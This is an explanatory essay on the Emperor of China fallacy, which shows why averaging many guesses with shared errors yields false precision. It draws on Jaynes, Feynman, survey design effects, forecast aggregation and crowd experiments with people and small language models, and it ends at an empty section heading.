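# The Emperor of China fallacy: why averaging uninformed guesses gives no precision

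## The story of the Emperor and the arithmetic behind it

The Emperor of China fallacy is the mistake of treating an average of many uninformed guesses as a precise measurement. The name comes from a story in which someone asks everyone in China how tall the Emperor is, though hardly any of them have ever seen him. By the usual formula, the average of their answers is accurate to a fraction of a millimetre. The arithmetic is correct, but the formula holds only when people's errors are independent, and people who have all heard the same rumours make similar errors. Anyone who pools survey answers, expert forecasts or scientific studies can make the same mistake.

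The fullest telling is by the theoretical physicist Edwin T. Jaynes. American Scientist's *Honesty in Inference* (2004) describes him as best known for championing maximum entropy, the principle that one should choose the probabilities that assume no more than one knows. The story appears in section 8.9, "Combining evidence from different sources", of his textbook on inference, *Probability Theory* (2003), which G. Larry Bretthorst edited for publication after Jaynes died in 1998. Jaynes's draft of the chapter, *Sufficiency, Ancillarity, and All That* (1995), already contains the full passage.

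### A billion guesses

Jaynes supposes that every person in China knows the Emperor's height to within a metre. This is a safe assumption, since anyone who guesses 1.7 metres for an adult they have never met will be within a metre of the truth. He assumes a population of one billion and imagines that someone asks them all.

The spread of the guesses is their standard deviation, roughly how far a typical guess is from the average guess (strictly, the square root of the average squared distance). Suppose it is 1 metre, and that two people are each wrong by exactly a metre. Each is as likely to be too high as too low, and one person's error doesn't help predict the other's. Four outcomes are then equally likely. In two of them the errors cancel, and in the other two the average is off by a full metre. The average squared error is therefore half a square metre, and its square root is 1/√2, or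 about 0.71 metres. The same reasoning gives 1/√N metres for N people. In general, averaging N independent measurements divides the random error by √N, which is called the square-root rule.

The result is the standard error, which is how far the average of a sample is likely to lie from the average of everyone the pollster could have asked. It is 10 centimetres with a hundred people and 1 millimetre with a million. With a billion it is about 0.03 millimetres, thinner than most human hairs. The Emperor's actual height, like everyone's, falls by about a centimetre over the day, which is far more than that error.

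The standard error measures how much the average guess varies from one random sample to another. If a pollster questions a thousand people picked at random, it is about 3 centimetres, so a second pollster who questions a different thousand will probably get an average within a few centimetres of the first. Both have a decent estimate of what the Chinese believe on average, but the calculation doesn't use the Emperor's actual height.

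Taking the survey to its limit makes this plainer. When a sample takes in a large part of the population, statisticians shrink the standard error further, multiplying it by the square root of the share of people who have not yet answered. Once everyone has answered, that share is zero and so is the standard error. The pollster then knows the average guess of the population exactly, and knows no more about the Emperor than before. (Jaynes gets 0.03 millimetres and not zero because he treats the billion answers as a billion measurements from an endless supply.)

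### What survives the averaging

Jaynes attributes the error to folklore. Almost none of the inhabitants have seen the Emperor, but they have talked about him and formed a common picture of him. One person's answer is therefore a clue to another's, even if neither influences the other when asked. In Jaynes's terms, the answers are not logically independent. He writes that the average reveals "something about the folklore, but almost nothing about the Emperor".

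An invented case shows the mechanism. Say the Emperor is 1.65 metres tall and popular legend has made him 1.95. One villager says 2.10 and another says 1.80. The first is 45 centimetres too high, and 30 of those come from the legend and 15 from the villager's own imagination. The second has the same 30 from the legend and then errs 15 the other way. Averaging the two removes the 15s and returns 1.95, the height of the legend. A billion more villagers would return 1.95 with more decimal places. The part of the error peculiar to each villager is private error, and the part they all have in common is shared error. Jaynes calls them random and systematic, and writes them into one rough formula:

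error in estimate = S ± R/√N

Here S is the shared error, R is the typical size of the private error and N is the number of answers. Only the second term shrinks as N grows.

From this he draws the rule of thumb that we cannot be sure the average of a million values is any more accurate than the average of ten unless we know that the shared error is less than about a third of the private error. The table shows the case where the shared error is exactly a third of the private error, S = R/3. Its last column combines the two parts as the square root of the sum of their squares.

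| Answers averaged | Private error left (R/√N) | Range of S ± R/√N | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.316R | 0.017R to 0.650R | 0.459R |
| 100 | 0.100R | 0.233R to 0.433R | 0.348R |
| 10,000 | 0.010R | 0.323R to 0.343R | 0.333R |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001R | 0.332R to 0.334R | 0.333R |

With ten answers, the private error may cancel almost all of the shared error, leaving 0.017R, or add to it, bringing the total to 0.65R. (The ± marks a typical range, so the error can be larger.) With a million answers, the private error is negligible and the total error is a third of R. If the private errors follow a bell curve, the average of ten is closer to the truth than the average of a million about 48 times in 100.

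A million answers still have a lower typical error than ten, 0.33R against 0.46R, so a cautious person would prefer them. But the error falls by only a little more than a quarter, with a hundred thousand times as many answers. The formula also shows why Jaynes pairs a third with ten. Private error in the average falls to the level of the shared error when N reaches (R/S)², which is nine answers for S = R/3. If the shared error were a tenth of the private error, this would take a hundred answers, and collecting more would again reduce the total error very little. These calculations assume that S is known. It can't be estimated from the answers alone, because adding 30 centimetres to every guess leaves their spread unchanged.

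Jaynes thought experimental physicists had understood this for generations. He quotes the French mathematician Henri Poincaré on the physicist's conviction that "one good measurement is worth many bad ones", and complains that statisticians leave the warning out of their textbooks, so researchers in the "soft" sciences never learn it. The complaint would not have been fair to the mathematician Thomas Simpson, one of the first people who tried to prove that averaging works. His letter *On the advantage of taking the mean of a number of observations*, read at the Royal Society in April 1755, discussed astronomers' habit of averaging their sightings. His essay on the same subject, *An Attempt to shew the Advantage, arising by Taking the Mean*, notes that almost all astronomers did this and that nobody, as far as he knew, had demonstrated why they should. He states his assumptions before doing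 any mathematics. The first is that nothing in the making or placing of the instrument pushes the errors constantly in one direction, which means S = 0.

### Pooling studies

Jaynes told the story to criticise meta-analysis, the statistical combination of separate studies of one question, which he believed psychologists and sociologists were practising on the strength of the square-root rule alone. If 25 experiments are each accurate to 10%, dividing by the square root of 25 makes the combined result seem accurate to 2%. But if all 25 laboratories bought their scales from a manufacturer whose scales read 5% heavy, the average will be 5% too high, give or take 2%, and adding a twenty-sixth laboratory with the same scales will not reduce that 5% error.

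He accepted pooling in some cases. Using the rules of probability, he showed that two separate conclusions can be combined in the simple way if, given the hypothesis and the background knowledge, seeing one set of data would reveal nothing about the other. Combining them then generally improves the inference. His description of the field was somewhat harsh, since meta-analysts do have methods for studies that disagree. For example, a random-effects model allows each study to deviate from the truth by a different amount, but it assumes that these deviations centre on zero. A bias common to every study produces no disagreement, so the model cannot detect it.

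A later retelling, *Do small studies add up?*, replaces the Emperor with Albert Einstein. It compares an imagined survey of millions of Americans, few of whom have any reason to know his height, with two documents that record it, an immigration form and a Swiss passport. Most people would trust the documents. But a standard meta-analysis weights each source by the inverse square of its standard error. Suppose the guesses have a standard deviation of 8 centimetres and the passport has a standard error of 1 centimetre. A survey of just one million people then has a standard error of 0.008 centimetres, and the formula gives it more than 15,000 times the weight of the passport.

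Pooling the raw data does not solve the problem either. Jaynes illustrates this with real figures for two medical treatments, in a scenario he admits to having simplified. In the first experiment, 20.8% of patients recovered on the old treatment and 14.1% on the new one. In the second, two years later, the rates were 78.9% and 76.0%. The old treatment did better both times, but when the patients from both experiments are combined, the new treatment appears better, by 67.1% to 48.0%. That gap is more than twenty times the sum of the two standard errors. Something other than the treatments had made recovery far more common by the second experiment, which included most of the patients on the new treatment. Unlike the folklore in the Emperor's story, this hidden factor changed between the experiments. The standard errors of the pooled rates, 0.25 and 0.61 percentage points, gave no warning of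 the problem, just as the Emperor's 0.03 millimetres gave none.

### The nose and the blank book

Another physicist, Richard Feynman, ran into the problem on California's State Curriculum Commission, which he joined in 1964. The commission advised the state's Board of Education on which schoolbooks to adopt. Feynman (1985) writes in *Judging Books by Their Covers* that members usually gave copies to teachers and administrators in their districts and collected reports. He did not know many teachers, so he read all three hundred pounds of mathematics books himself.

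The commission was discussing a set of three supplementary books from one publisher. Feynman said he could not judge one of them because the book depository had never sent it. The man from the depository explained that the book had not been ready by the deadline, so the publisher had submitted covers with blank paper between them. Six of the ten members had rated it anyway, compared with the usual eight or nine for other books. The blank book's average rating was slightly higher than those of the other two.

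Feynman's theory was that busy people assume plenty of others are reading the book and put down some number, and that averaging only the reports that come in hides how few there are. He does not ask where the numbers came from, but he mentions that the other members had gone to sessions where publishers explained their books, and that they had the two finished volumes in the set to judge by. If the ratings for the blank book came from either source, the average measured the publisher's reputation, much as the average in Jaynes's story measures the legend.

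Here Feynman introduces the Emperor, whom nobody may see. To find the length of the Emperor's nose, someone travels all over the country asking people what they think it is, then averages the replies. The result is very "accurate" because there are so many replies. Feynman concludes that when people have not looked carefully, "you don't improve your knowledge of the situation by averaging".

Feynman used the comparison a second time, but it fit less well. After he had resigned, the commission was about to recommend a science book that explained both a wind-up toy and a boy on a bicycle with the phrase "Energy makes it go". Feynman objected at a public meeting. His successor replied that sixty-five engineers at an aircraft company had approved the book. Feynman answered that any sixty-five engineers will include some poor ones, and that this was the Emperor's nose again. The board approved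 the book. A mixture of good and poor judges mostly produces errors that differ from judge to judge, which averaging handles well. Engineers who had read the book would also know something about it, unlike peasants who may not look at the Emperor. The comparison fits only if the engineers had not read the book carefully, or if they all had the same blind spot about what children can learn from the word "energy". Feynman does not say which he suspected.

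Neither Jaynes nor Feynman claims to have invented the story. Jaynes calls it an "old fable" and Feynman calls it a "famous old problem". Feynman's chapter is the oldest known printed version and predates Jaynes's draft by ten years. Jaynes may have taken the story from Feynman and changed the length of the emperor's nose to his height, or both may have heard it elsewhere. Later readers of Jaynes gave it the name "Emperor of China fallacy" in online discussions.

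Retellings of the story have added decimal places. In an undated web version, Imaginatorium's *The Emperor of China's Nose*, village chiefs hand out questionnaires to the peasants, and the court mathematicians arrive at 6.734602 centimetres. Many years later, more advanced mathematicians discard the extreme answers as the product of deranged minds and correct the figure to 4.980403. Both figures are given to a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre, but they differ by about 1.75 centimetres.

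## Why shared error does not average out

Jaynes's formula S ± R/√N treats the shared error S as a fixed number, but a pollster never knows its value. At best, the pollster can estimate how large it might be, for instance that the legend is probably within 10 centimetres or so of the Emperor's real height. Including that uncertainty in the calculation shows how far to trust the average and how many independent guesses would be equally accurate.

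### What a crowd is worth

Suppose that each answer has three parts:

guess = truth + shared error + private error

Nobody knows the value of the shared error, so the model treats it as a random number centred on zero, with a standard deviation of τ. The private errors have a standard deviation of σ and are unrelated to each other and to the shared error. Averaging n guesses returns the truth, plus the whole of the shared error, plus the average of the private errors. Variances (squared standard deviations) add when errors are unrelated, so

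variance of the error in the average = τ² + σ²/n

If each guess has a shared error of 0.1 metres and a private error of 1 metre, the average of ten guesses has a variance of 0.01 + 0.1 square metres, which is an uncertainty of 0.33 metres. The uncertainty falls to 0.14 metres with a hundred people and 0.10 metres with a billion. The square-root rule, which ignores the shared error, would give 0.03 millimetres for a billion people.

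Two people's errors resemble each other only through the part they share. The error correlation ρ is therefore the shared part of the total variance, τ²/(τ² + σ²), which here is 1/101, or about 1%. Nobody would notice a correlation that small by plotting one villager's errors against another's over many questions. But it is enough to ruin the survey. To find the effective number, set the variance above equal to (τ² + σ²)/m, which is what m people with uncorrelated errors would give, and solve for m:

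effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten villagers are equivalent to about 9 independent ones, a hundred to about 50, and a billion to about 101. For any positive ρ, this number never exceeds 1/ρ, however large n becomes.

| Error correlation ρ | Worth of 10 people | Worth of 100 people | Worth of a billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.17 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.70 | 3.26 | 3.33 |
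| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The denominator comes from survey research, where Leslie Kish published it in 1965 as the "design effect", the factor by which clustering inflates a survey's variance. To save travel, interviewers question several people in each neighbourhood, and neighbours tend to be alike. The formula holds when every cluster supplies the same number of interviews and everyone has the same chance of selection, according to a 2005 article in Statistics Canada's *Survey Methodology*. According to the same article, German interviews in the European Social Survey of 2002–03 came in clusters of about 18. If neighbours' answers correlated at 0.05, a thousand interviews in such clusters would be as precise as about 540 independent ones.

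A short derivation in *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (Kish et al., 1975) helps explain why small correlations matter so much. The variance of a sum contains one term for each person and one for each ordered pair of people. A hundred people make 9,900 such pairs, and a billion people make about a billion billion, so even with a faint correlation between people, the pair terms eventually outweigh the individual ones. Survey researchers can reduce this problem by visiting more neighbourhoods, because the peculiarities of each neighbourhood average out. The Emperor's pollster can't do this because people throughout China share the same error, as if all billion interviews came from one neighbourhood.

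Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the same problem for experts and other sources of information. They showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on precision "tend to be remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, put the result in terms of one more correlated expert, who usually adds very little. At a correlation of 0.5, a second expert raises the effective number from 1 to 1.33 and a third raises it to 1.5, but all the experts in the world could not raise it above 2. Real forecasts follow this pattern. According to *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025), a model with equal correlations explains why the gains from averaging more professional economic forecasters shrink so quickly. For three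 language models whose errors correlate at 0.77, the formula gives an effective number of 1.2. (*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which measured that correlation, gives 1.3, but that is the ceiling for any number of such models.)

### The king of Samoa

Jaynes claimed that the square-root rule can fail even when the answers are causally independent, meaning that no answer influences another. Some of his readers have objected online that villagers who have swapped folklore for years have influenced each other. They also point out that the average would be just as useless without the folklore, for example if the pollster asked about a king of Samoa whom nobody in China had ever discussed.

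The objection about folklore is right that the story is a poor example of causal independence, but Jaynes's claim is still correct. His laboratories with scales from the same manufacturer are a better example, because they need never have heard of each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, offer another. If sunny weather makes every juror more lenient, one juror's vote to acquit makes a second such vote more likely, though neither juror has influenced the other. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected many answers from each language model before any communication. On a given question, a model's answers varied independently around a common value that was often wrong, and averaging removed only the variation.

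Logical dependence need not follow the direction of cause and effect. The blog post *logical vs causal dependence* (2012) gives the example of a confession, which is evidence of yesterday's crime but cannot have caused it. The post also reports Jaynes's complaint that some writers had treated data sets as logically independent only because none causally affected another.

Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that competent jurors should tend to agree, because the same facts influence them all. This is why logical independence has to mean independence *given the truth*. Agreement is harmful only when the truth does not explain it. Suppose that each of 101 jurors is right 60% of the time and that their errors are independent given the truth. The majority is then right about 98% of the time, and a larger jury would come closer still to certainty, as the French mathematician Condorcet proved in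 the eighteenth century. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that jurors respond to the evidence shown in court, not directly to the truth. If that evidence is misleading in one case out of ten, even a jury of a billion will be wrong that often.

The king of Samoa example shows that logical independence is not enough either. Suppose we already know that people who hear the word "king" imagine a man of about 1.75 metres, give or take 10 centimetres. Learning one person's guess then doesn't help us predict the next person's, so the guesses are logically independent. But they contain no signal about the king's height, because people would have given the same guesses however tall he was.

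Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on evidence, the odds that the king is 1.90 metres tall rather than 1.60 are the starting odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the guess if he is 1.90 metres tall divided by its probability if he is 1.60. If the guess does not depend on his height, the two probabilities are equal (statisticians say that the likelihood is flat) and the ratio is 1, so even a billion such guesses leave the odds unchanged. Jaynes makes the same point in *Sufficiency, Ancillarity, and All That* with an experimenter called Sam, who has a pet theory and a thermometer that may be broken. If Sam knows that the thermometer is broken and that its readings therefore reveal nothing about the theory, the readings are equally probable whether the theory is true or false, and they should not change his belief in it.

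The shared-error model reaches the same result by a different route. Subtract the truth from each guess:

guess − truth = (stereotype − truth) + private error

The term in brackets is the same for everyone, so a lack of signal produces shared error even when people guess independently. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) derives the correlation between the errors of such forecasts as the variance of the outcome divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the forecasts. The more closely uninformed people agree, therefore, the more their errors are correlated. If the outcome has a standard deviation of 10, forecasts with a standard deviation of 20 have an error correlation of 0.2, and forecasts with a standard deviation of 5 have one of 0.8.

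This also reveals a trap in the effective number. Suppose the stereotype of 1.75 metres is right for men in general, whose heights have a standard deviation of 7 centimetres. The error correlation is then 49/(49 + 100), or 0.33, and a billion guesses are worth about three. That may sound like three people who know something. But a single guess has a typical error of 12 centimetres, and three guesses with uncorrelated errors of that size would bring it down to 7, which is the error the pollster would have made by saying "1.75" and asking nobody. The survey has only recovered the stereotype. (It would be informative to someone who had no idea how tall people are.)

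The guesses can also contain a very weak signal. In the last section's invented example, the Emperor was 1.65 metres tall and the legend made him 1.95. If one villager in a thousand had seen him and reported his height correctly, the average would fall by 0.3 millimetres. That is ten times the standard error, but the pollster could use it only if they knew, to a fraction of a millimetre, what the average would have been without the witnesses.

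### Einstein's height, with a bias term

In one example, 100 million Americans guess Albert Einstein's height. Their guesses average 173.9 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 12.7 centimetres (5 inches). His immigration form gives about 170 centimetres and his Swiss passport 175, each with a standard error of about 1.3 centimetres. Under the usual weighting, the survey gets almost all the weight, so the combined estimate is 173.9 centimetres.

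Adding background knowledge doesn't fix the calculation. The average height of European men born in the late nineteenth century was about 171.5 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 6.4 centimetres, but the formula gives this information only as much weight as four of the 100 million guesses.

A shared-bias term does help. Suppose half of the variance in a guess comes from an error that all respondents share. The error correlation is then 0.5, so guesses from 100 million Americans carry about as much information as two independent guesses. Combining the survey with the background figures gives about 172 centimetres, give or take 5. Adding the documents, which have a shared error of their own, gives 172.7, give or take 1.1, almost exactly the same as without the survey.

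The choice of one half is arbitrary and probably overstates the value of the survey. Before anyone answered, the background figures gave an uncertainty of 6.4 centimetres. The survey reduces this to 5.2, although few of the respondents had any reason to know the answer, because the shared error in the model does not depend on Einstein's height. If he had been 10 centimetres taller, the guesses in the model would be 10 centimetres higher on average. But people who guess from a stereotype would have given the same answers, so surveying them should not reduce the uncertainty at all. Some Americans have seen photographs of Einstein next to other people, so the right reduction is perhaps a little more than zero.

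### What averaging does achieve

The fallacy does not show that an average is worse than the guesses that went into it. In fact it can't be worse than they are on average, as a short piece of algebra known as Page's diversity prediction theorem shows. Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, state it as an identity:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the guesses − spread of the guesses

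Here the spread is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own average. Suppose the guesses are 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 metres and the true height is 1.6. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, with an average of 0.0367. The guesses average 1.7, and their spread is (0.04 + 0 + 0.04)/3, or 0.0267. Subtracting the spread from the average squared error gives 0.01, which is the square of the average guess's error of 0.1 metres. The average guess is as close to the true height as the two better guesses and much closer than the worst.

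Because the spread of the guesses cannot be negative, their average is never further off than a typical guess, however ignorant or correlated the guesses are. In the village with the legend of 1.95 metres, where private errors are about a metre, a typical villager is off by 1.04 metres and the average by 0.30 metres. The pollster was right to average the guesses but wrong to attach an uncertainty of 0.03 millimetres to a figure that was off by 30 centimetres.

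More varied guesses may also be worse, so Nobre and Fontanari disagree with people who read the theorem as a reason to seek out more varied opinions. If the guess of 1.9 metres becomes 2.5, the spread rises from 0.027 to 0.187, but the average squared error rises more, from 0.037 to 0.277, so the error of the average triples to 0.3 metres. The theorem also does not show how accurate an average is.

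### When the average is too cautious

Averaging probabilities can also lead to the opposite mistake, trusting a crowd too little. Suppose an event has a 50% chance based on what everybody knows, and two forecasters, each with some further evidence, both say 70%. If they relied on the same report, their average of 70% is right. But if their evidence is independent, given whether the event happens, each piece should count. A probability of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, so each forecaster's evidence multiplied the even starting odds by 7/3. Multiplying by 7/3 twice gives odds of 49 to 9, or a probability of about 84%.

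The right answer is then higher than either forecast, so no average of the two can produce it. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves a general version of this. When forecasters use different information and use it accurately, a method whose result always stays strictly between the lowest and highest forecast is never efficient in practice, meaning it loses or distorts some of their information.

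Forecasting researchers often correct for this by "extremizing", or pushing the averaged probability closer to 0 or 1. Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, report that these adjusted averages match reality better. They attribute this partly to forecasters holding separate evidence and partly to random error. Someone who should say 98% can err upwards by at most two points but downwards by many more, so random error pulls the average towards 50%. Taking the median forecast avoids this second problem.

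Whether the average should be pushed towards 0 or 1 depends on the probability the forecasters started from. If they started from 90%, two forecasters who now say 70% have both found evidence against the event. If their evidence is separate, the combined probability is 38%, so pushing their average up towards 1 would make it less accurate.

One common method of extremizing raises the averaged odds to some power. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* warns that this leaves the analyst free to choose the power. If the starting odds are even and the noise in each forecaster's evidence follows a bell curve, the right power is exactly the effective number, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between any two forecasters' noise. For the two forecasters at 70%, a correlation of 0 gives a power of 2 and a probability of 84%. A correlation of 0.5 gives 76%, and a correlation of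 1 gives 70%. The choice of power matters more as the panel grows. Ten forecasters at 70% support a probability of 99.98% if each has separate evidence, but only 70% if they have all read the same report.

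## What experiments show about crowds of people and panels of language models

Averaging guesses sometimes works extremely well. In 1906, visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth paid sixpence each to guess how much an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the tickets, threw out 13 that were defective or illegible, and analysed the other 787 in *Nature* the next year. He reported that the median guess (the middle one in order of size) was 1,207 pounds and the dressed ox weighed 1,198.

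Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went through Galton's working papers and found small errors in the published median and the ox's weight. The median guess was actually 1,208 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,197. The mean guess, which Galton published only after a reader asked about it, matched the ox's weight exactly.

The crowd's accuracy was partly luck. The guesses had a standard deviation of 62 pounds, which gives the mean a standard error of 2.2 pounds, so another crowd of the same kind would probably have missed by a pound or two. The standard error was still a fair guide to the real error, which it never is for guesses about the Emperor. The guessers could see the ox, and some were butchers and farmers used to judging cattle, so a heavier ox would have drawn heavier guesses.

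### Sweets, paper strips and books

Seeing the object does not always make the average guess accurate. Nobre and Fontanari had students at the University of São Paulo guess the number of sweets in a transparent jar, the length of a strip of paper and the number of pages in a book. The table compares the error of each average with its standard error, calculated from the spread of the guesses.

| Guessed quantity | Guessers | True value | Average guess | Standard error | Actual error |
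|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the ox (pounds) | 787 | 1,197 | 1,197 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Length of the strip (cm) | 139 | 22.4 | 22.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Sweets in the jar | 105 | 636 | 531 | 22 | 105 |
| Pages in the book | 139 | 784 | 561 | 17 | 223 |

The standard error is about right as a measure of accuracy for the strip, but it is too small by a factor of five for the sweets and thirteen for the book. The same 139 students judged the strip and the book, so a crowd's accuracy can vary widely from one question to another.

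Nobre and Fontanari also drew smaller groups at random from the 105 students who had guessed the sweets. The average of five students' guesses came within 5% of the truth about 14% of the time, and larger groups came that close less often. A single student was more likely to do so than a group of twenty or more. The average of all 105 guesses was 16.5% too low, and the larger the group, the more reliably its average landed near that wrong number.

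They conjecture that crowds owe their reputation to selective attention, because people retell the story of the ox and forget the book. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, examined a less selective record, the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists have predicted American economic indicators every quarter since 1968. In almost 10,000 rounds of forecasts, the average beat every individual forecaster less than 2% of the time, and it beat most of them less than 70% of the time. Reia and Fontanari's simulations confirmed that with no shared error, the average would have beaten most forecasters nearly always. If shared error had been far larger than individual error, all the economists would have missed on the same side, about half of them would have been closer than the average, and the average would have beaten most of them about 50% of the time. The actual result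 fell between these two cases. It shows that the ox is a poor guide to what averaging usually achieves, though it doesn't prove that researchers leave their failures unreported.

James Surowiecki opened *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004), the book that made the phrase popular, with Galton's ox. He gives four conditions for a wise crowd: diversity of opinion, independence, decentralisation (people can draw on local knowledge) and a way to aggregate the answers. A poll about the king of Samoa could easily have independence and diversity but no signal. Surowiecki says each person should have some private information, which could supply a signal, but he allows this to be only an eccentric interpretation of the known facts.

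### Sharing numbers and sharing reasons

If independence matters, a crowd's estimates should get worse when people see each other's answers. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested this in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, with 144 students in Zurich in groups of twelve. Each student answered six questions about geography and crime statistics, five times each, and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds, the students saw no other answers on two of the questions, the group's average on another two, and everybody's answers on the remaining two. The experimenters avoided questions the students would have known nothing about, so the study did not test the Emperor's case.

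The first-round answers show how much the result depends on the kind of average. The experiment used a figure of 184 people per square kilometre for Switzerland's population density. The students' median guess was 130, but a few enormous guesses raised the mean to 2,644. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026), which compares ways of combining judgments, also finds that the median does better overall than the mean. Lorenz and colleagues used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses. Both the median and the geometric mean limit the influence of huge guesses, but neither removed the error the students shared. Both were too low on all six questions, the geometric mean by between 12% and 55%.

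When students saw each other's answers, the spread of their guesses shrank sharply, but the error of the group's average fell only slightly. The students also became more confident. A standard error calculated from the fifth-round guesses would have been much smaller than one calculated from the first round, although the average was hardly any better.

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, got a very different result by letting people talk. At a TEDx event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people answered eight general-knowledge questions in writing, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

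Complete records survived for 280 groups, or 1,400 people. The average of four group answers had 49.2% less error than the average of all 1,400 first guesses. Second guesses on questions that nobody had discussed improved the average by less than 3%, so time to reconsider does not explain the difference. Navajas and colleagues also could not reproduce the groups' accuracy by combining the members' first guesses with any of seven simple rules, such as taking the median or following the most confident person. When they repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 100 students, the participants mostly reported that they had "shared arguments and reasoned together". Four of these laboratory groups together, only twenty people, were also more accurate than the average of the whole auditorium.

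Discussion made guesses within a group more alike, as in Zurich. But the groups' answers were less biased than the averages of their members' first guesses, so talking had removed some of the shared error. The groups also differed more from each other afterwards, which is useful when averaging across groups. The average of five revised guesses, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of all 5,180 original guesses.

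The most likely reason for the contrast is that the Zurich students could share only numbers, while the people in Buenos Aires could share reasons. Someone who knows the height of another tall building can help four others estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower. The two experiments also differed in their questions and in who influenced whom, and both differences can matter. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect depends on the combination of how centralised the network is and how the first guesses are distributed. Discussion can spread only knowledge that somebody in the group has, so years of discussing the Emperor gave his subjects only a legend.

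### Recovering what a minority knows

Sometimes a few people know the answer and the rest outvote them. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because Philadelphia is a large and famous city in that state, but the capital is Harrisburg.

Their remedy is to also ask each person what share of the others will say yes. The right answer is then the one that is more popular than people predicted. Prelec, Seung and McCoy use an idealised model to explain why this works. Suppose everyone starts with odds of 7 to 5 that Philadelphia is the capital, and knows that 95% of people (20 in 21) would say yes if it were and 67% would say yes if it were not. Philadelphia is not the capital, so 67% say yes.

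By Bayes' rule, someone whose memory suggests yes should be 67% sure that Philadelphia is the capital, and so expects 86% of voters to say yes (0.67 × 95% + 0.33 × 67%). Someone whose memory suggests no should be 83% sure that it is not the capital, and expects 71% to say yes. The average prediction across all voters is 81%. Only 67% actually say yes, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer.

The model has a twin, based on the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

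| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| How sure the yes voters are | 67% | 67% |
| How sure the no voters are | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are identical, but the correct answers are opposite, so no method that uses only votes and confidence could get both right, however many people took part.

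On 490 real questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was largest for state capitals, at 48%, and was 14% for general knowledge. In another set of questions, art professionals priced paintings. For a painting worth $100,000, a typical professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive paintings are rare, so they leaned towards low prices. The vote counted this shared knowledge once per voter, much as the Emperor's poll counts the same legend a billion times.

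The second question gives a clue to what the average would have been without the few villagers who have seen the Emperor, which his pollster lacked. In practice, people's predictions would be far too rough to reveal one witness in a thousand. If nobody has seen him, there is no eyewitness knowledge to recover. Prelec and colleagues accept this limit, since their method finds the best answer given the respondents' evidence.

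### One model, hundreds of answers

An experimenter can repeat the Emperor's poll under controlled conditions by asking a language model the same question hundreds of times and checking the answers. In November 2026, Fortuna and Bertalanič did this with 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 fairly small models, about 350 from each model on each question, before the models saw any other answers. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer that is a hundred times too large has an error of 2.

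Depending on the model, between 30% and 63% of single answers were off by a factor of more than a hundred. For the median model, 90.6% of the variance in these errors came from the error shared by all its answers to a question. The error correlation between two answers was therefore 0.906, so thirty answers were equivalent to 30/(1 + 29 × 0.906), or 1.10, independent answers. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had scattered around the truth instead of around the model's own typical answer, averaging would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%.

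Still, these models had more information than the Emperor's subjects. According to the fitted trends, when the true answer was ten times larger, their estimates were typically three to six times larger, whereas uninformed estimates would not have risen at all. The models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, so their estimates tended towards about two million.

Fortuna and Bertalanič then tried to improve the panels by giving each model its teammates' answers over two rounds of revision. This cut the typical spread within a team by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged. The same happened to the students in Zurich, to a lesser degree. The models also received their teammates' reasoning, but the teammates were copies of the same model, so this added little new information. A model that revised its own answer without seeing any others improved at least as much.

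Adding variety also did little. The experimenters raised the sampling temperature, a setting that makes answers more random, in four of the models. The spread of the answers more than quadrupled, but the error of the team's average changed by about 1% at most. Combining five different models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies, but none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than a team of copies of the single best model. These were small models with their extended reasoning switched off, so the figures may not hold for the strongest ones.

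### Panels of different models

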